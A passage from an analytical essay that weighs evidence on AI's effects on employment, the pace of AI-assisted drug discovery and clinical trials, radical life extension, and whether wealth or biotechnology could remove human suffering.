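This is the strongest evidence so far that AI itself reduces hiring of beginners, at least in programming. Remote work is an unlikely explanation, because its spread didn't follow the timing of GitHub's contracts. But Raymond and Dillon also estimate that a general slump in technical jobs explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. They can't tell whether the people these firms turned down found work elsewhere. Their data end in June 2025, so they probably understate what newer tools can do. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the finding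 does little to promote its products.

The effect is still hard to find across the whole economy. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey and found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either. These findings are consistent with fewer openings in particular professions, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted as unemployed.

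Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Over the past year, 11% of firms that use AI cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that cut staff said AI had played an important part. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people they never hired.

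AI has also created work. UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* reports Goldman's estimate that construction trades serving data centres employ 319,000 more people than they would have on their usual trend. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

### Three paths

The damage will depend on how quickly AI displaces people and on whether they have an income when it does.

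| Path | Who bears most of the cost | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption with adjustment | Young people who can't get a first job, and older workers in shrinking trades | Firms hire fewer beginners, but experienced staff keep their jobs and people who move keep their pay |
| Rapid displacement with income support | Taxpayers and owners of capital, while displaced workers lose careers and status | Experienced workers lose jobs in large numbers, but poverty and missed rent payments don't rise |
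| Rapid displacement without income support | Displaced workers, their families and the places where they live | The same job losses, followed by evictions and debt as benefits run out |

In late 2026 the evidence mostly fits slow adoption of AI. One exception is that a smaller share of laid-off workers now regain their old pay, though that figure covers job losses of every kind. The American economy also lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but one month of data is weak evidence.

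Slow change can still hurt workers. British output per worker grew well under 1% a year during the Engels' pause, yet the weavers' pay fell for decades. Slow change is better because it gives us a chance to help people adjust while jobs are still available. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who lost jobs to imports and applied for retraining and longer benefits. To estimate the effect of this help, he used the fact that some officials approved more claims than others. Workers who got the help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage faded by the end.

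The pandemic is the nearest precedent for rapid job loss with income support. The United States lost about 22 million jobs in two months in early 2020. Congress sent out cheques and raised unemployment benefits, and the poverty rate, counting those payments, fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020. A rich country can therefore protect incomes through a sudden collapse in employment if it chooses to. But people expected the jobs to return, and most soon did. Voters might be less patient with a programme that had no end date, and money wouldn't replace an occupation someone had spent 20 years learning.

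The China shock was slower, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of the earnings that households in exposed places lost. Some of the people who lose earnings to AI may live in countries that pay almost no unemployment benefit. India does a great deal of programming for foreign firms, and Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring there. If anything, hiring slowed somewhat more in India than at headquarters.

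### Would faster growth shorten the pain?

Optimists reply that the British waited so long because their economy grew so slowly. Output per worker took 60 years to rise 46%, which would take four years at 10% annual growth. If wages recover once the economy has built enough capital, as in Allen's account, rapid growth should make them recover sooner, and a richer government can afford to compensate people sooner.

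New employers might also appear faster. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that in the computer age, American firms that existed in 1978 had lost 5.7 million jobs by 1998, while firms founded in that period had come to employ over 45 million people. Recent studies they cite find 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help people start one. However, these studies count applications and registrations, and most new businesses never hire anyone.

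The counter-argument is that people don't adapt faster because the economy grows faster. Training as a nurse takes about as long at 10% growth as at 2%. Suppose AI eliminates 40 million American jobs, about a quarter of the total, and each displaced worker needs two years to find another. The number out of work at any time, once the process is under way, is

$$U = \frac{D \times r}{T}$$

where D is the number of jobs lost, r is the years each person needs to recover, and T is the number of years over which the losses are spread. Over 20 years, 4 million people would be out of work at a time. Over five years it would be 16 million, close to a tenth of the workforce, on top of ordinary unemployment.

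Squeezing the losses into five years would probably add to the total suffering as well as the peak. In this simple version the total is the same either way, because 40 million people each lose two years, so optimists could say it is better to get it over with. But each person would lose more than two years if 16 million were competing for the same openings. Based on Davis and von Wachter's figures, a layoff seems to cost workers about twice as much when unemployment is high.

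Esposito and Zhang get a similar result from a model in which established firms take time to expand and new products take time to reach customers. A sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about 0.25%. Esposito and Zhang both work at the AI company micro1. Their model, like Korinek and Suh's, has a single household that owns everything, so nobody in it goes hungry. The result is still a reason to care about how quickly AI improves, even if the lost work always comes back.

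The optimists' reply is strongest for problems that money can solve. Rapid growth would make it easier to cover a displaced bookkeeper's rent, provided the government has a way to deliver the money. If a legislature took three years to agree on a new benefit, people would go without it for 15% of a 20-year transition but 60% of a five-year one.

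## How fast AI could end disease and ageing

The third condition, that medicine defeats disease and ageing, depends on discovery as well as money. A richer government could pay a displaced worker's medical bills, but only for treatments that exist. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years' progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

By the end of it, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections and most genetic disease. Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. Doctors could prevent Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not reverse the damage in people who already have it. He also expects cures for most mental illness, and thinks the human lifespan could double to 150. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make these predictions and that they will "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

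### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living cells. A tiny number of researchers make them, and often the same person makes several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came years after they first became possible. Most don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

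He concludes that more talent would produce many more discoveries, and guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often. He means AI that would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods and telling robots or people which experiments to run, rather than software that analyses data for biologists.

CRISPR is one of his main examples, but it only partly supports him. A Japanese team noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, and it was 2012 before Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that the system behind them could cut DNA at a chosen point. Bad judgement caused some of that delay. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out in 2003 that the sequences belonged to a bacterial immune system, and several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. But Mojica made his discovery by matching the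 sequences to the DNA of viruses, and biologists hadn't sequenced enough viral DNA for even a cleverer scientist to do that much earlier.

His forecast for cancer also goes further than his own figures support. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so achieving it with only 100 years of progress would require discoveries that lower death rates faster than the current trend.

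Amodei himself lists five things that would limit even very intelligent AI:

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Good data are often missing, especially clean measurements of a single biological effect.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that extra intelligence barely improves predictions.
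- People have laws, habits and suspicions, including rules on clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

He thinks AI would gradually find ways past many of these limits, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. But the limits are why he expects progress to be ten times faster and not a hundred. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments would fail and researchers would have to repeat them.

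### The wait for trials

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls only from 10 years to 7.3, because testing still takes seven years.

| | Discovery | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years |
| Discovery ten times faster, testing twice as fast | 0.3 years | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
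| Both ten times faster | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1 year |

Seven years is, if anything, an underestimate. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for testing a drug in people, and only about 7.9% of drugs that start this testing win approval.

Faster discovery would still help, because companies could test many drugs at the same time. After the first 7.3 years, ten times as many new drugs might arrive each year, provided there were enough volunteers, doctors and money for ten times as many trials. The delay is a bigger problem when researchers have to learn from one trial before designing the next drug. Amodei allows for "a few tries", and three in a row at 7.3 years each would take 22 years. To fit three tries into ten years, each round of testing could take no more than three years, and to fit them into five, only about 16 months.

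The COVID vaccines are the best precedent for testing at that speed. Moderna and American government scientists, helped by years of earlier research, settled on a design within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. The American drug regulator, the FDA, authorised the vaccine that December. Amodei thinks that regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, and that an excellent drug could go from start to finish in about a year. But the COVID trials produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for some volunteers to develop the disease.

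### How testing could get faster

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups, one taking the drug and one not:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

The effect size, d, is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs only 25. Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such death, however well the drug works.

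Regulators already accept tiny trials for some rare diseases. In May, the FDA (2026) approved the drug Bizengri for a very rare bile duct cancer after a trial of 19 patients with no comparison group. Seven patients responded, for about 3 to 13 months. Taking the drug may be a reasonable gamble for people with no good alternative, but the trial couldn't show whether it helped patients live longer.

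A response of this kind is a surrogate measure, something doctors can observe early in place of the outcome they care about. Some surrogates are very good, such as the amount of virus in the blood, which lets doctors tell within weeks whether an HIV drug is working. Others have been disastrous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial of two of these drugs, patients who took them died more than twice as often as those given a placebo.

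Surrogates matter most for ageing, because a trial that waited for people to reach 150 would take many decades. Amodei guesses that the most important need is a reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing, one that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing itself. Several "biological clocks" are meant to estimate this from chemical changes in the body. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says that its lung drug rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six of these clocks. Nobody has yet shown that people whose scores fall in this way live longer.

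Researchers could also test drugs on people who are already old. In rich countries, about 6% of people in their early eighties die each year. A three-year trial of roughly 4,000 of them would have a good chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth. Heart researchers have run larger trials. The trial wouldn't show how many decades the drug might add to a 40-year-old's life, but a positive result would be much stronger evidence than a result from an ageing clock.

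The most ambitious idea is to replace trials with simulation. A simulation would have to predict what a drug does to a whole body over several years, and regulators would have to trust it. Today's models are far from that. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded, has a drug-design system that predicts how molecules fit and stick to proteins. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports the company's claim that the system is more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, in the hardest cases. No outsider has replicated that result. Even a perfect prediction of how a drug binds to a protein doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help the patient.

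A less ambitious simulation could screen out bad drugs before anyone took them. About 13 drugs now enter trials for each one approved. If simulation caught half of the failures, that number would fall to about seven. This would save a lot of money and spare many volunteers, but testing the drug that worked would take just as long.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

Drug trials have three main phases. Phase I checks safety and dose, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on a larger group. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) tracked 75 drugs from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with a Phase I result succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate, but that only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal.

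*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether the target plays a large part in the disease, a biological question that AI hasn't yet made easier to answer. But the Phase I advantage may instead come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

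With only ten drugs, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so these figures can't rule out a large improvement or decline. More recently, IQVIA (2026), a drug-industry data company, also found that AI-enabled drugs did about as well as others in Phase II, and that too few had reached Phase III to analyse. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, report that AI shortens the early stages of discovery by around 30% to 70%, while the chance of approval stays at the usual 8% to 12%.

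Rentosertib is further along in testing than any other drug that AI helped to discover from the start. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein that nobody had linked to scarring, and to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the work before human trials at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo.

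That is promising, but fewer than 20 people took that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A Phase III trial that began dosing patients in September 2026 is designed to follow 320 people for a year. The trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The drug, first tested in humans in 2021, would then reach patients around 2030, roughly ten years after the project started. On these figures, AI would have saved about three years out of thirteen, close to the 2.7 years in the illustrative example.

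Isomorphic Labs has raised far more money but has fewer results in patients. The Decoder's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion to scale AI drug discovery* quotes Hassabis describing its "mission to solve all disease". The company raised another $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) described it as still preparing for its first trials, which it had hoped to begin by the end of the year. If one of its drugs started human trials in early 2027 and testing took seven years, it would reach patients in 2034, one year before the end of the ten-year period in which Hassabis thought AI might help end disease.

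By November 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that a decision is due in mid-March 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug is debatable, because Nimbus, which discovered it, relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Khairil and colleagues refer to a few approved "AI-assisted" treatments, but that category is much looser.

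There have also been failures, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists three. In 2022, Exscientia abandoned the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. In 2023, a drug from BenevolentAI didn't work well enough. In 2025, Schrödinger stopped a trial after the treatment killed two patients. Most drugs fail, so we can learn little about AI from three failures.

All of these drugs came from specialised tools, mostly several years old, rather than from anything like powerful AI. Slow trials limit AI's effect and also delay the evidence about it, so results from drugs that the models of 2026 help to design won't be available until the 2030s.

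Newer models might show their value first in early research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. This could be an example of what Amodei has in mind, since CRISPR also came from studying enzymes in bacteria. But The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case is better evidence that AI can help expert researchers than that it can replace them. Either way, a new enzyme is a long way from a treatment. The first CRISPR therapy was approved 11 years after the 2012 CRISPR paper.

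### Longevity escape velocity

Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life less than most people expect. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years of age, so someone whom medicine saves from cancer at 80 is likely to die of something else before long. If medicine prevented a fraction f of deaths at every age, life expectancy would rise by about

$$8 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

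years. Cancer causes up to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so eliminating it would add about three years. Preventing 90% of all deaths at every age would add about 27. To raise life expectancy from 80 to 150 in this way, medicine would have to make death about 430 times rarer at every age. In practice, people could live to 150 only if medicine slowed ageing itself or repaired the damage.

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each year. Suppose someone can expect R more years, and medicine adds g years for each year that passes. The person then lives for another

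$$\frac{R}{1-g}$$

years. A 40-year-old who can expect another 40 years would get 50 if g were 0.2, 80 if it were 0.5, and 400 if it were 0.9. At 1, the expected end never gets any closer, although accidents and violence would still kill people.

An American aged 65 could expect to live another 15.2 years in 1970 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of about 0.09 years per year. Gains would have to come about 11 times as fast to reach one year per year. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would nearly achieve this if gains in life expectancy sped up by the same amount, but they might not.

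Aubrey de Grey, the British researcher who popularised the term, thinks people could reach escape velocity without fully understanding ageing. He compares the body to an old car, which lasts as long as someone keeps fixing it. He proposes repairing several kinds of damage, including lost cells, worn-out cells that don't die, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. An imperfect treatment that made a 60-year-old biologically 30 would give the patient about 30 years before the damage returned, and by then doctors should have something better. In 2021, de Grey put the odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036 at 50%.

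Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic and expects people who look after their health to reach that point by the early 2030s. He assumes that AI will simulate biology well enough to replace most slow human testing, and that tiny robots will later repair the body from inside. Without faster testing, his date is hardly possible, because a drug that started trials today would reach patients around 2033. De Grey's date depends less on simulation, but researchers haven't yet produced the dramatic rejuvenation of old mice that he regards as the first milestone.

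The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, that radical life extension was implausible this century unless medicine could markedly slow ageing. They found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They calculated that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to live to 100.

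De Grey and Kurzweil expect that exception. Olshansky and colleagues make a strong case that ordinary medicine won't bring escape velocity, because it has already prevented most early deaths and there is little left to gain. But their data cover 1990 to 2019, when no treatment proven to slow human ageing was in use, so the data can't show what one would do. Past trends don't support the optimists either. Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but most of that gain came from saving children and young adults. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122, although far more people now reach 100.

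As evidence that ageing may be treatable, Amodei points out that some turtles live 200 years and that some drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The turtles show that an animal can age slowly, but not that a drug could slow ageing in people. The rodent results are more relevant, and rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, has lengthened the lives of mice in several laboratories. But rats and mice live only two or three years, and many treatments that work in them fail in people. These results are a good reason to run human trials, but they are too weak to predict when a treatment for people might arrive.

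### From a working treatment to everyone who needs it

Billions of people would also have to get these treatments, and medicines have often reached poor countries late. HIV is the best-documented case. In 1996, doctors showed that a combination of drugs could turn HIV from a nearly always fatal infection into one people could live with. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350 a year. Even so, only around 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were getting treatment at the end of 2003.

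Foreign aid then paid for a huge expansion of treatment. Half of all people with HIV were on treatment by about 2016, 20 years after the breakthrough, and about 77% by 2024. AIDS killed more than a million people every year from 1997 to 2010. Government policy, as well as cost, kept people from getting treatment. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and Harvard researchers later estimated that his government's delays had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

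Amodei guesses that half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. HIV treatment took two to four times as long to reach half of the people who needed it worldwide. This comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, because international guidelines didn't recommend treatment for everyone with HIV until 2015, and the drugs require daily pills for life. As he notes, a vaccine that people needed only once would be much easier to deliver. Aid agencies have also become faster. The FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months at a time, in June 2025, and the first doses for public programmes reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Those shipments covered only a small fraction of the people at risk and depended on donors who were cutting other aid.

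Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2030 and finds a treatment for a major disease within four months. With seven years of testing and a 20-year lag like HIV's, the treatment would reach half of the people who need it in 2057, just after the 30-year limit in the stricter test of the last-generation claim. If the first two attempts failed in trials and each had to finish before the next began, the date would be 2072. On Amodei's timetable, the date would be between 2035 and 2040.

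## Whether technology could remove suffering itself

The fourth condition is that people find ways to relieve suffering not caused by poverty, disease or ageing. How much such suffering would remain depends on how we distinguish it from pain and dissatisfaction. Pain is an unpleasant sensation, usually in some part of the body. Suffering is a state so bad that the person strongly wants it to stop. It can happen without pain, as in panic or grief, and pain can happen without suffering, as when some patients on morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Dissatisfaction is the judgement that one's life isn't good enough.

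Good medicine would remove much pain. About a quarter of American adults have chronic pain, much of it from worn joints and bad backs. But even in a world without disease, people would still break bones and give birth. Wealth does less to reduce suffering. Evelyn Bromet and colleagues surveyed about 89,000 people in 18 countries and found that 5.5% of those in the richer countries had had major depression in the past year, compared with 5.9% in the poorer ones. Medicine might cure depression, but rich people also get divorced, lose friends and bully one another. Dissatisfaction may be the hardest to remove, because people tend to raise their standards as their lives improve.

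### Getting used to a better life

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of reported happiness to return towards its earlier level after good or bad events. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, psychologists long believed that genes mostly determine how happy a person is and that people adapt to any change quickly and completely. If they were right, ending scarcity and disease would not make anyone happier for long.

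Studies that followed the same people for years weakened this view. Lucas (2007), in *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being*, concluded that divorce, widowhood, unemployment and disability bring lasting changes in well-being. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues combined data on 65,911 people from 188 publications and found that an event can affect people's moods very differently from their judgements of their lives. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which the losses in well-being from widowhood, divorce and unemployment lasted, while the gains from marriage and having children faded.

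That is fairly encouraging for the last-generation claim, which is mostly about removing bad things. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people hadn't fully adapted to severe disability even after many years. Preventing it should therefore bring a lasting benefit. They also found that people didn't fully adapt to unemployment, which AI may make more common.

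The evidence on whole countries is more discouraging. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but that a country doesn't seem to get happier as it gets richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends this finding with data from up to 123 countries. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a rise in everyone's income leaves nobody further ahead. Another is that growth also brings harms, such as pollution and weaker communities. O'Connor adds that happiness in India stagnated despite strong growth, which counts against the common view that growth makes people happier until they escape poverty.

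On the largest estimate O'Connor reports, an extra percentage point of growth each year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point on a ten-point scale. But the growth AI optimists expect is far outside the range of the data. If the economy grew 10% a year instead of 2%, it would be about seventeen times larger after 30 years, and the same estimate would imply an extra 2.4 points of happiness, which is a huge gain. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, especially since O'Connor thinks long-run growth has no meaningful effect on happiness. Still, the paradox doesn't show that such rapid growth would leave people no happier.

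The flat trend may also hide some real improvement. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) argue that people keep reinterpreting the scale. Someone who would have called her life an 8 in 1955 might call the same life a 6 today, because she knows how much better life can be. They try to correct for this by comparing how people rated their lives at the time with how people rate the past, and find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. But the correction depends on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was.

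### How much happiness money buys

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. The data were about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, who were asked on their phones several times a day how they felt.

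Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that both had been partly right. Happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15% to 20%. Among people in the middle, it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest it rose even faster. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

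The effect was small everywhere. The correlation between happiness and income (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.09, which means that income accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people. Median happiness was only about 5 points higher out of 100 at $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly

$$1.2 \times \log_2(\text{ratio of incomes})$$

If the same pattern held as people got richer, a tenfold rise in income would add about 4 points. In Kahneman and Deaton's figures, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. But the sample left out people without jobs and people in poor countries, who have the most to gain from money.

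Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a high income may be unable to relieve heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the data don't show this. Income wasn't randomly assigned, and the analysis didn't adjust for other influences on happiness, such as health. The least happy people at $200,000 are also different people from the least happy at $50,000. Suppose debt makes one man miserable and grief another. If both got a large raise, the first man would leave the unhappiest group and the second would stay in it. Money would then seem not to help the unhappiest people, even though it had helped the first man a great deal.

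Lotteries avoid most of this problem because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw and got 3,362 responses (*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, 2020). The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so it didn't remind winners of their win.

| Outcome | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | Could it be chance? |
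|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Very unlikely |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | Unlikely |
| Happiness | 0.016 | Yes |
| Mental health | 0.013 | Yes |

The gain in life satisfaction was about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and showed no sign of fading, which is evidence against complete adaptation. To compare these results with ordinary differences in income, Lindqvist and colleagues converted each prize into a yearly payment. Measured this way, money raised life satisfaction about as much as the usual comparisons between rich and poor people imply, but raised happiness and mental health by only about a third of the amount they imply. Much of the link between income and these two measures may therefore have other causes, such as healthy people earning more.

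In a rich country with a generous welfare state, money seems better at reducing dissatisfaction than at improving mood. Cash grants have improved wellbeing in Kenya and Malawi, at least in the short run. But lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, whereas AI would presumably make the neighbours richer too. If comparison matters as much as Easterlin thought, even the modest gain in Sweden may overstate the benefit of an AI boom.

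### Raising the baseline

David Pearce proposes changing the biology that sets people's mood. He argues that all suffering depends on brain states that evolved because they helped genes spread, and that we have no reason to keep them once we can do better. He told William Joy in 2025 that "genome reform" could replace the biology of suffering with a different system of signals and motivation.

Pearce wants people to keep feeling better or worse as things go well or badly, but with even the worst experiences mildly pleasant. EA Forum's *David Pearce* gives his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". He doesn't want everyone to feel the same bliss all the time, since a person in that state would have no reason to eat or look after a child. Suppose a burnt hand now feels like −8 and a good meal like 4, on a scale from −10 to 10. Adding 10 to every experience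 makes them 2 and 14. The gap is still 12, so the person has the same reason to prefer the meal.

This argument is clever, but it works only if people can feel better than 10. If they can't, the scale must be compressed into the range from 0 to 10. The burnt hand becomes 1, the meal becomes 7, and the gap between them halves to 6. Signals that were already faint might then be lost among ordinary changes of mood. Pain also seizes attention in a way that a slight loss of pleasure may not.

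In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed eliminating suffering in three stages. Doctors would first strengthen the brain's dopamine system, which drives reward and motivation, by adding dopamine-producing cells and weakening the feedback that restrains them. They would then improve the function of serotonin, which he links to calm. Finally, gene therapy would permanently remove the genetic basis of suffering.

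Thirty years of research have made each stage look harder. Dopamine seems to increase desire more than enjoyment. In a large study of Parkinson's patients, most of whom took drugs that boost dopamine, roughly one in seven had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping. Common antidepressants, most of which act on serotonin, beat placebos by only about 0.3 standard deviations. A 2025 study of more than five million people, including nearly 700,000 with depression, linked the illness to almost 700 genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

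A more realistic path would begin with better drugs for people who are ill, followed by gene therapy for adults whose pain or depression nothing else relieves. Parents might then choose embryos with a lower risk of severe mental illness, and much later healthy people might raise their own baseline well-being. Embryo selection can't help anyone already born, so the last-generation claim depends on treatments that work in adults. Pearce's full goal, ending suffering in all sentient life, goes far beyond that claim. As Ludwig Raal writes introducing an interview with him, it would require knowing who and what can suffer, which may one day include digital minds.

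### People who feel no pain

Some people already live without pain. In 2006, researchers described six members of three families from northern Pakistan who had never felt any. All six had mutations that disabled SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. The research began with a boy who performed in the street, pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof. The six others had all injured their lips or tongue by biting them as small children, and most had broken bones or had bone infections that nobody noticed at the time.

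Drug companies hoped to imitate the mutation's effect in a milder, reversible form, but drugs that block the channel have done poorly in trials. One reason may be that people born without the channel also have unusually active natural opioids. When researchers gave a 39-year-old woman with the mutation naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, she felt pain for the first time.

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, is a more encouraging case. Doctors discovered her insensitivity to pain when she was in her sixties, after she needed hardly any painkillers for a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled it, but she had lived a long and fairly ordinary life. She also had the lowest possible scores on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. In 2019, her doctors and geneticists at University College London reported that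 she was missing a piece of DNA they named FAAH-OUT. This piece normally keeps a neighbouring gene, FAAH, active. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that resembles the active ingredient in cannabis.

Cameron is a strong example for Pearce's supporters, though she also forgets words and loses her keys more than she would like. But she is one person, and the missing DNA affects many other genes. When Pfizer gave people with painful knees a drug that blocks FAAH, their anandamide rose but their pain was no better than on a placebo. In 2016, another FAAH drug killed a volunteer in a French trial, probably because it also acted on other targets in the body. A mutation present since before birth may have effects that a drug taken in adulthood can't reproduce.

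The best new painkiller is suzetrigine, which blocks a channel related to the one that SCN9A encodes. The FDA approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain. Its maker, Vertex, tested it in a trial of about 1,100 people after tummy tucks and another of similar size after bunion surgery. Over 48 hours, it lowered pain by about 1 point more than a placebo after tummy tucks and 0.6 points more after bunion surgery, on a scale from 0 to 10. A combination of an opioid and paracetamol did about as well after tummy tucks and better after bunion surgery. Suzetrigine's main advantage is that it doesn't seem to be addictive. In a trial for chronic sciatica, pain fell by about 2 points whether people took the drug or a placebo. Suzetrigine is useful in the days after an operation, but it is far from a general remedy for pain.

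### Could AI cure mental illness?

Amodei includes most mental illness in his "compressed 21st century", because he thinks medicine would probably cure or prevent it within 100 years even without AI. He describes four routes:

- Researchers could find new drugs and work out the genetics of mental illness.
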